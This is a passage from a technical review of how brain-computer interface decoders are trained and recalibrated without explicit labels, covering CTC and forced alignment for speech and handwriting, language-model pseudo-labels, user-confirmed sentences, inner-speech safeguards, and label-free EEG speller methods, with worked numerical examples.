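Newer alignment methods address the problem of orientation by adding information about the task. *Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) matches the distributions separately for each task condition, such as each direction a monkey had to reach in. Labeling the directions makes it possible to detect a rotation that would otherwise leave a set of evenly spaced directions looking the same. On seven datasets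 from monkeys, the method had an average R² of 0.476 in its long-term test, where the decoder was worse than always predicting the average in 6.8% of cases. Over all 1,356 pairs of sessions from the same animal, the average R² was 0.371.

On the new day, the alignment needs the conditions but not the monkeys' measured movements. In free use, nobody has recorded which direction the user was aiming for. PRI-T could in principle supply these directions, but its errors would then enter the alignment too. Zhao and colleagues also worked entirely with recorded data, so they did not test what happens when a user reacts to the realigned decoder.

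Both approaches may be harder to apply outside cursor control. *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023) found no apparent benefit from the factor-analysis stabiliser in an interface for attempted handwriting, possibly because handwriting involves more independent patterns of activity. PRI-T depends on a cursor moving across a screen towards a target.

The strongest alternative to inferring cursor targets is a short calibration task. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* reports that a participant with ALS gained control after 40 seconds of calibration. In the later home study by Card and colleagues, the participant still calibrated his cursor on prompted targets every day. This took 16.9 minutes a day with a linear decoder and 9.2 minutes after the researchers switched to a recurrent neural network. He used the cursor for about two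 hours a day. Inferring targets would save him the calibration time and could also correct drift during the day without him having to notice it and stop. The software already did this for his speech decoder, refitting it in the background while he talked.

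## Speech, where neither sound nor timing is available

The rules for labelling cursor movements use the positions of the cursor and the target in every time bin, but attempted speech has no such coordinates. Researchers can ask a person who cannot speak to try to say a displayed sentence, so they know the words and their order. They still don't know when the person attempted each sound, and they have no recording of the intended speech.

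Most speech decoders predict phonemes, the individual sounds of a language, and software can look up a prompted sentence's phonemes in a pronouncing dictionary. Every 80 milliseconds, the decoder that Card and colleagues used gives probabilities for 39 English phonemes and for silence. A three-second sentence has about 38 of these time frames but perhaps only 20 phonemes. Dividing the frames evenly among the phonemes would mislabel many frames, because people pause and hold some sounds longer than others.

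### Adding up every possible timing

Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control*, worked with a woman who had lost her speech to a brainstem stroke 18 years earlier. She silently tried to say prompted sentences while 253 electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity. The researchers describe the lack of timing information as a major difficulty, and they addressed it with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method from automatic speech recognition.

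With CTC, the network gives each frame a probability for every phoneme and for a "blank", which means that no new phoneme starts there. Any sequence of frame labels can be turned into a sequence of phonemes by merging repeated labels and then deleting the blanks. Suppose the prompted word is "at", with the sounds A and T, and the recording has three frames. The network's current output is:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
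|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| T | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Blank (–) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Five sequences of labels reduce to "at", and the probability of each is the product of its three entries:

- A A T: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126
- A T T: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126
- A T –: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036
- A – T: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168
- – A T: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063

These probabilities add up to 0.519, the probability the network gives to "at" regardless of timing. The loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, about 0.66, and training adjusts the network to reduce it.

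The sum also implies a soft label for each frame. In frame 1, the sequences that start with A make up 88% of the total, so training pushes the network's probability for A up from 0.6 towards 0.88. In frame 2, the shares are 36% for A, 31% for T and 32% for the blank, so no symbol clearly dominates. These labels combine the known order of the sounds with the network's current estimate of their timing, so they change as the network improves.

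A real sentence has far too many sequences to list. With 38 frames and 20 phonemes, none of which occurs twice in a row, there are about 450 trillion. The software sums their probabilities by keeping running totals from frame to frame. The Viterbi algorithm works similarly for cursor targets, but it keeps only the best alternative at each step instead of adding them all.

CTC assumes that the participant attempted every sound in the prompt, in order. If the participant skips a word, the loss still rewards the network for finding that word somewhere in the recording.

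### Deciding when each letter was written

The other standard approach is to estimate the timing first and then train on it. Willett, Avansino and colleagues (2021), in *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting*, had participant T5 attempt to write sentences by hand. His hand was paralysed, so no pen movement showed when he started each letter. Willett said in an interview with the interface equipment maker g.tec (2020) that the team used hidden Markov models to infer when T5 wrote each letter, and then trained a recurrent neural network.

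This is called forced alignment, because the order of the letters is fixed and only their timing is free. It generally works as follows:

1. Researchers make a template of the neural activity for each letter.
2. They join the templates in the order of the prompted sentence. The hidden state is the writer's position in this chain.
3. At each time step, the state can stay where it is or move forward, which allows for fast and slow writing.
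4. The software finds the path through the chain that best matches the recording. The path gives a start and an end for every letter.
5. The network trains on these times as if someone had observed them.

Templates only work if the activity is much the same each time the person writes a letter. T5 attempted each of 31 characters 27 times. After the researchers corrected for differences in speed, every character had its own consistent pattern. They also decoded the velocity of the imagined pen, and the resulting path for each letter was recognisable even though the decoder had not been trained on that letter. This is good evidence that T5 was attempting the movements he was asked to make.

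He wrote 90 characters a minute with 5.4% of them wrong. Over all five test days, the raw error rate was 5.9%. The researchers afterwards applied a language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is, and this reduced the error rate to 0.89%.

Forced alignment uses only one timing. If a hidden Markov model gave the same probabilities as the table above, it would choose A – T, although that sequence has only 32% of the total. CTC also uses the other 68% and is simpler to set up. *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a later study of T5's handwriting, switched to CTC and reports that it performs about as well as training on exact times.

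Explicit alignment is still useful when researchers want to know the times of attempted movements. In *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, a participant typed by attempting finger movements. The network's output reflected neural activity accumulated over time, so it did not show exactly when he attempted each keystroke. The researchers adapted the handwriting method to estimate these times afterwards.

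### Building a voice to aim for

An interface that produces sound needs more than phonemes as its target. Metzger and colleagues took their targets from other voices, recording a hired speaker for the smaller sets of sentences and using text-to-speech software for the largest. A pretrained network, HuBERT, then converted each recording into a sequence drawn from 100 speech units. The decoder learned to predict this sequence with CTC, so the speaker's timing did not have to match the participant's. Other software turned the predicted units into sound, which the researchers converted offline to the participant's own voice using a short recording from before her stroke.

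Listeners who transcribed this speech got a median of 8% of words wrong for a set of 50 phrases, 28% for a set of 529 phrases, and 54% for general sentences from a vocabulary of 1,024 words.

The speech came about eight seconds late, according to Ellery in an article for the University of California. *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*, by Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues, describes the group's next system, which produces fluent speech in 80-millisecond steps. Ellery reports that the participant, Ann, cannot vocalise, so the researchers again simulated a target with text-to-speech. They also used her voice from before the injury to make the output sound like her.

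Their network is a transducer. It also sums over possible timings, but each output depends on its earlier outputs, and it can start producing speech before the sentence ends. In offline tests, it could run indefinitely and detect on its own when speech was under way.

In the same year, Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, produced a voice with even less delay for a man with ALS. UC Davis' *First-of-its-kind technology helps man with ALS ‘speak’ in real time* explains that their algorithm maps neural activity to the intended sound at each moment, so it needs a target sound for each moment. The researchers knew from the screen which sentence he was trying to say, and they aligned his neurons' firing patterns with the sounds they believed he was producing at the time.

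The voice followed his brain activity within 25 milliseconds, about the same delay as when people hear themselves speak. Listeners understood almost 60% of the words, compared with 4% when he spoke without the interface. He could say words that were new to the system, interject, stress a word, turn a statement into a question and sing short melodies.

A reference recording in another voice has its own rhythm and intonation, and nobody knows whether the participant intended them. Metzger and colleagues judged their system partly by the acoustic distance between its output and the reference recording, which measures accuracy only on the assumption that the participant intended to sound like the recording. Listeners' transcriptions are a better test because the researchers know which words the participant was trying to say. Researchers can test intonation similarly by asking the participant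 for a question or a statement and checking which one the system produces.

### Training on text that a language model has corrected

Outside the laboratory, there is no prompt either, so researchers have to infer the words, as they infer the target of a cursor. Language helps because most sequences of letters or sounds are not sentences. If the decoder produces "I wamt a glass of watet", a language model can correct it, and the corrected sentence can serve as a pseudo-label.

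Willett and colleagues used recorded data to test retraining a decoder on text corrected by a language model. Without retraining, an old decoder got 11.1% of characters wrong when sessions were two to seven days apart. Retraining lowered the raw error rate to 7.3% for sessions up to seven days apart.

*Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* turned the idea into a system called CORP, short for "continual online recalibration with pseudo-labels", and tested it live with T5. After each sentence it does the following:

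1. The network turns neural activity into probabilities for each character.
2. A simple language model with a vocabulary of 130,000 words proposes several candidate sentences.
3. A larger one, GPT2-XL, rescores them, and the best becomes the pseudo-label.
4. The network trains on this sentence with the CTC loss, mixed with data from earlier days so that it doesn't forget what it has learned. Added noise and shifts in the average firing rates make it less sensitive to drift.
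5. Training stops when the loss falls below a threshold, because going further would fit the network to mistakes in the pseudo-labels.

An update took about nine seconds, while T5 took 36 seconds to write a sentence. He used the system in 15 sessions over 403 days. With CORP, 6.2% of words were wrong on average, compared with 26.5% for the original decoder left unchanged. About ten sentences were enough to recover most of the lost accuracy.

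In offline tests, training on the true sentences gave a word error rate of 2.1%, and training on CORP's pseudo-labels gave 3.7%. Removing the language model and training the network on its own uncorrected output raised its character error rate from 4.8% to 19.2%. Cursor decoders that learned from their own output without using the target had a similar problem. In both cases, the labels need to contain information that the decoder does not already have.

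T5 copied sentences from a screen throughout, although CORP never used these prompts. The sentences came from a standard collection of published English, the kind of text language models predict well. Someone chatting with family uses more names, jokes and unfinished sentences.

### When the likely sentence is the wrong one

The language model's preference for common sentences can also work against the user. Write s for a sentence and r for the recording. The software looks for the sentence with the highest

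P(s | r) ∝ P(r | s) P(s)

where P(r | s) says how well the sentence fits the neural activity and P(s) how common it is. Suppose a user wants to complain that "the nurse was curt". The activity favours "curt" over "hurt" by 4 to 1, but the language model considers "hurt" 50 times as likely. The combined odds are 12.5 to 1 for "hurt", so the system reports an injury.

Metzger and colleagues give examples of such errors. "You have no right to keep us here" came out as "You have no right to be out here", and "Did you know him very well" lost its "very". A listener would notice a garbled sentence, but nothing in these sentences shows that they are wrong. The language model does not always have this much influence, however. In the same study, the network alone got 29.4% of phonemes wrong and the full system 18.5%, so most of the information came from the brain.

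If the software retrains on "the nurse was hurt", it learns to associate the activity for the first sound of "curt" with an H. One such label does little damage because that sound also occurs in many words that the language model gets right, and because CORP keeps training on older data with known sentences. Recurring errors are a greater risk. For example, the system may replace a friend's unusual name with a common one every day, and it will always mislabel the name if it is outside the vocabulary.

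The CORP study tested how sensitive the method is to bad labels by randomly replacing, adding and deleting letters in the true sentences. The retrained network's errors rose almost in proportion to the errors in the labels, but more slowly once a language model had corrected its output. Random letter errors are a mild test because they mostly cancel out over many sentences, and because a language model can detect them, which it cannot do for its own mistakes.

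Direct voice synthesis avoids the problem, so the participant at UC Davis could use new words. But people understood only about 60% of what he said. Listeners have to do the guessing that a language model would otherwise do, though they know the speaker and can ask him what he meant.

### Two years of sentences checked by their speaker

Card and colleagues instead asked their participant, T15, to rate the decoded text. After each utterance, he saw the text, could correct it by looking at buttons or moving the cursor, and then rated it "correct", "one word wrong", "mostly correct" or "incorrect". They told him to be strict, counting "cat" for "cats" as an error, and explained that his ratings would be used to improve the decoder.

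The system builds on the one in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, which likewise decoded a phoneme every 80 milliseconds and used a series of language models to find the words. The researchers trained the new decoder on prompted sentences and on everyday sentences that T15 had confirmed as correct, again with CTC. During background refitting, the software randomly assigned each newly confirmed sentence to the training data with a two-in-three chance and kept the rest for testing. It adopted an updated decoder only if that decoder did better on the test sentences. T15 could also choose to read up to 20 prompted sentences at the start of a day.

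He used the interface on 444 of 653 days. From day 281 after his operation, his carers could set it up without a researcher, and his use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. He communicated 183,060 sentences, nearly two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. He kept a full-time job and preferred the interface to his other means of communication.

In formal tests with prompted sentences, the newest decoder got 99.2% of words right. Everyday accuracy was lower:

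| T15's verdict | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Corrected by T15 | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | about 8% |

Word accuracy and the share of perfect sentences are hard to compare, because one wrong word makes the whole sentence count as wrong. His utterances averaged about 11 words. If errors were independent, 53% of such sentences would be perfect at a word accuracy of about 94%. If errors cluster in difficult sentences, the true word accuracy is lower. The everyday total also includes months with older decoders. Even so, Card and colleagues acknowledge that decoding was not consistently as accurate in conversation as in prompted speech.

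Confirmation catches fluent errors that a language model cannot detect. T15 rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only "mostly correct", and nobody but him could say which part was wrong. The labels also don't depend on how he speaks, so confirmed sentences were still valid labels after he switched from trying to speak aloud to moving his face without making a sound. He found the silent method less tiring, and his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute.

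The ratings are still T15's own reports. He said that he pressed the wrong button for less than 1% of sentences, but the researchers had no independent way to check. Confirmed sentences are also a biased sample, since long sentences are less likely to be decoded entirely correctly. The decoder therefore gets the fewest labels for the sentences it decodes worst. Corrections could supply some of the missing labels, but they take the user's time. In the sentences T15 corrected, he changed about one word in eight.

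### Words the user does not mean to say

Every label so far concerns which words the user intended, not whether the user intended to say them. Many people talk to themselves silently. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a speech interface might pick up this silent speech.

Four participants with implants in motor cortex either attempted to say seven short words or only imagined them. The neural patterns for the words were similar in both cases but weaker for inner speech. In three participants, the researchers also compared whole sentences, and a decoder trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on imagined sentences. Inner speech can be useful as a means of control because it takes less effort than attempted speech. A real-time decoder with a 125,000-word vocabulary got between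 26% and 54% of the words wrong when participants deliberately imagined sentences.

The researchers then looked for inner speech that they had not asked participants to produce. One participant, T12, memorised sequences of three arrows and reproduced them with a joystick. The researchers could decode the directions from activity in a speech area, presumably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. They could not do so when she had a single arrow to remember, or a drawing of lines that called for similar movements. In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes, and a decoder limited to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. When the researchers asked participants to think about things such as a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish, so the method could not decode complete private thoughts.

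Attempted and inner speech do differ in average neural activity along what the researchers call a "motor-intent" dimension. They mixed the two kinds of speech at random, so drift could not explain the difference. When they removed this dimension from the data, a decoder confused attempted words with imagined ones much more often but still recognised the words about as well. The difference was present even in a participant who could move only his eyes, so intending to speak evidently affects activity in motor cortex even when no movement follows.

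Kunz and colleagues used this to build a safeguard into training. They trained a network on attempted sentences labelled with their phonemes and imagined sentences labelled as silence. In offline tests, it decoded attempted speech as well as before and produced almost nothing for inner speech. However, the labels came from instructions to attempt or imagine speech, and a stray thought may not resemble a sentence imagined on request.

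The other safeguard is for interfaces that run on inner speech, which would not work if it were silenced. The user unlocks the decoder by thinking of a keyword. In real-time tests with T12, the system correctly detected whether she had done so 98.75% of the time. T15 communicated some 400 sentences on each day he used his interface. If each had required a keyword, the same error rate would have caused about five mistakes a day.

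A user might mark a decoded sentence as correct because the words are right, even though they were only thinking it. Background recalibration would then train the decoder to treat that kind of activity as speech. A rating button for "I didn't mean to say that" would supply the missing label.

The harm from a leaked sentence depends on what happens after decoding. In T15's system, the words appear on his own screen first, and he chooses whether to have them read aloud. He can also switch on a privacy mode in which the software saves nothing. A system that produces a voice within 25 milliseconds of the brain activity leaves no time for such a choice, so the decoder itself has to distinguish speech from everything else. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* reports that a brain-to-voice system for people with ALS stayed largely quiet during coughing and other people's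 conversations. The result for conversations is more reassuring, because Kunz and colleagues found that listening to words can activate the same areas as trying to say them.

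## Learning from signals with no labels at all

Some methods rely on a regularity that holds whatever the user wants, such as the fact that someone spelling a word attends to one letter at a time. They don't need to guess what the user wanted at a particular moment. Every label so far has depended on such a guess, whether from an instructed target, a later click or a likely sentence. Unlike methods that match neural activity across days, these methods can also start without a decoder from an earlier day.

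Researchers developed most of these methods for electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller* describes the classic application, in which a screen shows a grid of letters and flashes whole rows and columns in random order. A flash that includes the letter the user is attending to is called a target, and any other flash is a non-target. The EEG shows a positive peak about 300 milliseconds after a target. One response is too noisy to rely on, so the software repeats the flashes and combines the evidence.

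A decoder normally learns the difference from a calibration session in which researchers tell the user which letter to attend to. Without that session, the software records what flashed and when, but not which flashes were targets.

### Solving for the two average responses

Suppose the speller uses two kinds of flashing sequence. Whichever letter the user has chosen, 40% of the flashes in the first kind include it, and 10% in the second. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each brain response be a single number. The responses average 2.6 in the first kind of sequence and 1.4 in the second. With μ₊ for the average response to a target and μ₋ for the average response to a non-target,

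0.4 μ₊ + 0.6 μ₋ = 2.6

0.1 μ₊ + 0.9 μ₋ = 1.4

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.3 (μ₊ − μ₋) = 1.2. The two averages therefore differ by 4, and substituting back gives μ₊ = 5 and μ₋ = 1, although no individual flash has a label.

These averages are enough to train a decoder. In the least-squares formula for cursor decoders, the labels appeared only in the term RᵀV. If targets have the label +1 and non-targets −1, that term depends only on the two average responses and the number of flashes of each kind. The rest of the formula can be computed from unlabelled data.

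In *Learning from Label Proportions in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Hübner, Verhoeven and colleagues (2017) built a speller on this principle. Targets made up 3 of every 8 flashes in one kind of sequence and 2 of every 18 in the other. Thirteen healthy volunteers each copied a 63-character sentence three times, and the decoder started untrained each time. They spelled 84.5% of characters correctly, compared with 3% for guessing. After the first seven characters, which took about three minutes, accuracy averaged 90.2%. Decoding the whole sentence again with the final decoder corrected most of the early mistakes. The method worked poorly for one volunteer, whose brain responses were weak even when the researchers used the true labels.

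With enough data, the method is guaranteed to find the correct averages, but only if targets evoke the same average response in both kinds of sequence. Targets that come at longer intervals can evoke a different response. If the average were 6 instead of 5 in the second sequence of the example, the observed mean would be 1.5, and the equations would give 4.8 and 1.13. More data would not remove that error. To make the responses as similar as possible, Hübner and colleagues mixed the sequences at random and added ten meaningless symbols to the grid, so that every flash lit up the same number of symbols. They compared the responses in 26 statistical tests and found one significant difference, in a volunteer who nevertheless spelled well.

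The method also amplifies noise. In the example, μ₊ is three times the first mean minus twice the second, so an error of 0.1 in the first mean adds an error of 0.3 to μ₊. If the rates were 20% and 10%, that error would be 0.9. The rates should therefore be far apart, but raising the share of targets means lighting up more letters at once, so it takes more flashes to identify the right one.

### Trying every possible goal

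An ordinary speller does not need the special sequences if the software uses the fact that the user attends to the same letter throughout a selection. With 60 flashes, 10 of them targets, there are about 75 billion ways to choose which flashes were the targets. In a grid of 36 letters, only 36 of these correspond to a letter, so the software can try all 36.

Sosulski and Tangermann (2023), in *UMM*, do this in the most direct way. For each letter, they assume that it was the attended one, sort the responses into targets and non-targets accordingly, and measure the difference between the two averages. Suppose that four letters flash one at a time and the user attends to B, which evokes a response of 5, while the others evoke 1. If the software assumes B, the difference is 5 − 1 = 4. If it assumes A, the difference is 1 − (5 + 1 + 1)/3, or about −1.3, because B's strong response is now among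 the non-targets. The letter with the largest difference in either direction wins. Real responses consist of many measurements, so the method compares

d(s) = Δμₛ Σ⁻¹ Δμₛᵀ

where Δμₛ is the difference between the averages if letter s was the target, and Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to noisy and correlated measurements.

Sosulski and Tangermann replayed recordings from earlier experiments. For healthy volunteers using visual spellers, the method identified more than 99% of letters correctly, starting with the first. For eight people with ALS, it identified 77.86% correctly, compared with 97.5% for the calibrated decoder in the original study.

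The minus sign in the example explains why. To improve its estimates, the software carries over the average responses from earlier letters, labelled with its own decisions. If it wrongly picks A at the start, it stores a target response that is weaker than the non-target response. The next letters then seem to fit best with the difference reversed, so the software repeats the mistake. In one version of the method, the software got every letter wrong for three of the eight patients. Their speller flashed whole rows and columns, which makes such a reversal more likely than flashing random groups of letters does.

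The software can detect the reversal by comparing two versions of the method, one that carries over earlier averages and one that uses only the current letter. Each version's confidence score depends on how far its best letter is ahead of the runner-up. Normally, the first version scores clearly higher because it also draws on earlier letters. In a reversed case that the researchers examined, its total confidence was hardly higher than the second version's. *Exploring new territory* (2024) applies the same two versions to a speller in which each symbol flickers in its own coded pattern.

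An older approach gives every possible goal a probability instead of picking one. *A Bayesian Model for Exploiting Application Constraints to Enable Unsupervised Training* (Kindermans, Verstraeten and Schrauwen, 2012) does this with expectation maximization. The software first uses a decoder with random weights to compute a probability for each possible goal. It then refits the decoder to the labels that each goal implies, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. Speech decoders trained with CTC get soft labels for the timing of sounds in a similar way.

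Kindermans, Schreuder and colleagues (2014), in *True Zero-Training Brain-Computer Interfacing*, tested this live with ten healthy volunteers, using sounds instead of flashes. Six loudspeakers around the volunteer each played their own tone 15 times per selection, and the volunteer attended to one of them. The decoder started each block of 30 selections from random weights and got 67% of selections right, compared with 17% by chance and 92.1% for a calibrated decoder. Each letter took two selections, so only 52% of letters were right at first, but re-analysing each block with the decoder as it stood at the end raised this to 69%. Calibration had taken 30 additional selections, during which the volunteers wrote nothing.

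A decoder that starts from random weights can also learn the two classes the wrong way round. Kindermans and colleagues therefore ran five pairs of decoders, with the two in each pair starting from opposite weights. After each selection, in each pair they kept the decoder that fitted the data better and reset the other to the opposite weights. This works because one tone in six is a target, so no single tone stands out from the other five in the direction that a reversed decoder would have to detect.

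### When two goals fit equally well

If the two classes are interchangeable, the comparison fails. Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, came up against this problem in a task where a cursor moved by itself on a grid of 5 by 5 squares. The user had a target square in mind and judged each movement as right or wrong, which evoked different EEG responses. The software had neither the target nor examples of the two responses, and it found both together:

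1. It takes one square as the supposed target and labels every past movement as right or wrong for that square.
2. It trains a classifier on the EEG responses with these labels, leaving out one response at a time, and checks how well the classifier predicts the one left out.
3. It repeats this for every square. The square whose labels are easiest to predict is the likely target.
4. Until one square is clearly ahead, it chooses movements that will help to distinguish the remaining candidates.

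Now suppose the only possible targets are the two ends of a line. Every step towards the left end is a step away from the right end, so the two targets give each step opposite labels. A classifier separates the two groups of responses equally well whichever group is called "correct", so both targets get the same score, however long the user continues. In general, two goals are indistinguishable if they give opposite labels to everything the machine has done. Opposite corners of a grid have this property as long as the cursor does nothing but move.

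Iturrate and colleagues broke the symmetry in two ways. First, they let the cursor signal that it had reached the target. Doing so in the middle of the line is wrong whichever end is the target, so the user's brain response shows which group of responses means "wrong". Second, they favoured the labelling in which the "wrong" responses had more power, because brain responses to errors have more power on average. Both methods add information from outside the unlabelled data.

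Eight volunteers each watched 500 cursor actions over about 50 minutes. On average, the cursor reached 6.88 correct targets and 1.50 wrong ones per person. The first target took 165 actions and later ones about 60, because the software could reuse the labels from earlier targets. More than 90% of the inferred labels were correct. In a simulation with the same signals, a conventional decoder reached 3.97 correct targets, because calibration took about 200 actions, and 0.10 wrong ones. Skipping calibration therefore saved time but led to more mistakes. The method also assumes that users keep the same target until the cursor reaches it. If they change their minds, the software may need far longer or assign many wrong labels.

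*The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) applies the same reasoning to other signals. A user opens a vault by entering a four-digit code on a touch interface, and the machine works out the code and the meaning of the user's actions at the same time.

### Finding a face that someone has in mind

*Self-Calibrating BCIs* (Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2025) extended the consistency method from the few dozen possible goals of a speller to a continuous range of goals. Participants kept a face in mind while other faces appeared on a screen, one every half second. An image generator had produced all the faces, each from a list of 512 numbers, so the researchers could measure the distance between any two. They assumed that the EEG response to a face reflects its distance from the one in mind.

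Their algorithm, CURSOR, takes any face h as a hypothesis and calculates the distance from h to every face the participant saw. It then trains a simple model, such as linear regression, to predict these distances from the EEG. If h is the face in mind, the predictions should be good. But if h is unlike all the faces shown, its distances to them are nearly equal and easy to predict even without EEG. The algorithm therefore trains a second model on the same data after shuffling the EEG responses, and scores the hypothesis by the ratio

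S(h) = error with shuffled responses / error with the real responses

A score above 1 means that the EEG helped.

The dataset had 9,234 pairs of images and EEG responses from 29 people. When the researchers ranked 60 candidate faces by score, the true face ranked 6.6 on average, compared with about 30 by chance. They also used an optimiser to search for the highest-scoring face, and the result was at an average distance of 0.93 from the target. To interpret such distances, they asked 53 volunteers to look at a face and then pick it out from a pair. At a distance of 1.6, the volunteers were right only half the time, which is no better than guessing. However, the volunteers judged faces at set distances, not the faces that the optimiser had recovered.

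The main reservation is how the researchers prepared the data. The participants had been thinking of 17 different faces, so to get enough responses for a single target, the researchers combined all the recordings and replaced the images. If someone had seen a face at distance 12 from their target, the new dataset paired that person's EEG with a newly generated list of numbers at distance 12 from the new target. Nobody had seen the new images, so this assumes that only distance matters. It also makes the search easier, because the original images for each target lay along a single path. If that path were a straight line starting at the target, a hypothesized target further back on the line would have the same distances plus a constant, and linear regression would predict them equally well.

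The result shows that EEG contains usable information about similarity and that the scoring rule can extract it without labels, but not that the system could find a face during one person's session. Grizou and colleagues did not test live use or transfer between people, and they used only one face generator. They consider the amount of data required a major obstacle to practical use.

### How much the outcome reveals about the command

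All of these methods need a list or a space of possible goals. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, do without one. They assume that people give less erratic commands when an interface is intuitive, whatever they are trying to do. With x for the user's command, s for the situation and s′ for the situation that follows, they look for the interface with the highest mutual information:

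I(x; s, s′) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

H(x) is the uncertainty about the command before seeing the outcome, and the second term is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a user gives four commands equally often, H(x) is 2 bits. If every outcome then reveals which command the user gave, the mutual information is 2 bits. If every outcome leaves two equally likely commands, it is 1 bit. If the user has given up and always sends the same command, the mutual information is 0 bits.

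The measure is the sum of two others: how well the command predicts what happens next, and how well the situation predicts the command. The first measure alone can't distinguish a normal keyboard from one with shuffled keys, which gives its user as much control because each key still produces one letter. The shuffled keyboard scores lower on the second measure because its user will hesitate and press wrong keys.

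Reddy and colleagues first scored interfaces from earlier studies, using 540,000 time steps of people typing by eye gaze, controlling simulated robot arms and playing a video game. The scores had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with how well the users did. They then had 12 volunteers use a mouse to move a cursor, but the software rotated the direction of movement by an unknown angle. The software tried a rotation for ten movements, estimated the mutual information and chose another. In under 30 minutes, it found rotations that let the volunteers reach targets much faster.

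For most of them it settled near either 0 or 180 degrees. People find a completely reversed mouse fairly easy to use, so their commands are about as regular as with a normal one. The method finds an interface that a person can operate, but that interface may not move the way the person naturally intends.

Mutual information was a misleading score in a game where the user had to land a spacecraft and an automatic assistant prevented crashes. The assistant helped the user land by ignoring many of their commands, but this lowered the mutual information, so better assistance scored worse. The researchers fixed this by measuring a command's effect on the end of the game instead of the next moment. They found the problem by comparing the scores with the true results, which wouldn't be available where the method is meant to be used. The largest interface they trained had 8 parameters, while a linear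 cursor decoder with 40 neural features has 80.

### Brain responses to errors

People also produce a measurable EEG response, called an error-related potential, when they notice an error. According to *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, this response occurs both for a person's own errors and for those of a machine the person is watching or using. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, reviewed more than a decade of work and concluded that software can detect these responses from single events. The software can then undo the action or use the response to adapt the decoder.

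In the grid task, a classifier trained on true labels was right only 68% of the time on average. Yasuhara and Nambu (2025) note in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control* that the effect of context on detection is still poorly understood, especially when the user is doing something else at the same time.

Unreliable signals can still be good enough for adaptation. Gürel and Mehring (2012), in *Unsupervised adaptation of brain machine interface decoders*, simulated a cursor user whose brain produced an error signal whenever the movement was more than 20 degrees off. The software tried different decoders and favored those that led to fewer error signals. After training, signals that were right 80% of the time gave results statistically indistinguishable from those with perfect signals. At 60%, the cursor's error was about 30% higher, and at 50% learning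 failed.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose a detector is right with probability q, whether or not there was an error. If one decoder makes errors at a rate e₁ and another at a rate e₂, their rates of alarms differ by

(2q − 1)(e₁ − e₂)

At 80% reliability, 60% of the true difference remains. This falls to 36% at 68% reliability, 20% at 60%, and zero at 50%. The better decoder still has fewer alarms on average as long as reliability is above 50%, but the software needs more data to identify it. This holds if false alarms are equally likely with every decoder. If fast movements set off the detector even when they are correct, the software will learn to avoid them.

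Gürel and Mehring also tried a version without error signals. They assumed that users send stronger commands when they have to compensate for a bad decoder, so their method favored decoders that required less effort. This worked too, though less well than error signals with 80% reliability, and combining the two worked best.

False alarms do more harm when the software acts on each one. Suppose a speller gets 90% of letters right and automatically deletes a letter whenever an error detector, which is right 80% of the time, raises an alarm. Of 100 letters, 10 are wrong and the detector removes 8 of them, but it also removes 18 of the 90 correct ones. The remaining text is 97% correct, but the user has to write those 18 letters again. If deleting a wrong letter by hand takes one selection, automatic deletion saves time only when it removes more wrong letters than correct ones, so this user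 makes less progress than without the detector. With a speller that is right only 60% of the time, the same detector would remove 32 wrong letters and 12 correct ones, and the user would make more progress than without it.

An alarm also gives little information about what the user wanted instead. With two options, it identifies the intended one, but in a grid of 36 letters it rules out only one letter. Even so, Spüler, Rosenstiel and Bogdan (2012) used error responses to adapt a speller during use and reached an average accuracy of 96% (*Online Adaptation of a c-VEP Brain-Computer Interface*). In free spelling, their participants wrote 21.3 error-free letters a minute. The system still had a calibration stage, though adaptation shortened it.

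### Choosing an assumption

The best results for a visual speller that flashes random groups of letters come from trying each letter as the possible target. Sosulski and Tangermann's method made one or two mistakes in 1,260 letters on recordings from a study where the best earlier label-free method had got 85.7% of letters right. Replayed recordings are a more trustworthy test for spellers than for cursors, because someone copying a text attends to the next letter whatever the decoder does, whereas a cursor user reacts to every movement.

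Known proportions are more useful when signals are weak or the speller presents one option at a time, because the classes can then become reversed. The equations show which average belongs to the targets, so only noise can cause a reversal. Hübner and colleagues compared their method with expectation maximization on the same recordings. After five characters, their decoder was well above chance in every run, while expectation maximization ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. By the end of the sentence, expectation maximization was better in most runs. So it makes sense to begin with known proportions and switch to expectation maximization once there are more data, or to combine the two. For a speller that uses six tones, Hübner and colleagues suggest giving one tone no function, so that it is never a target and the other five are targets one time in five.

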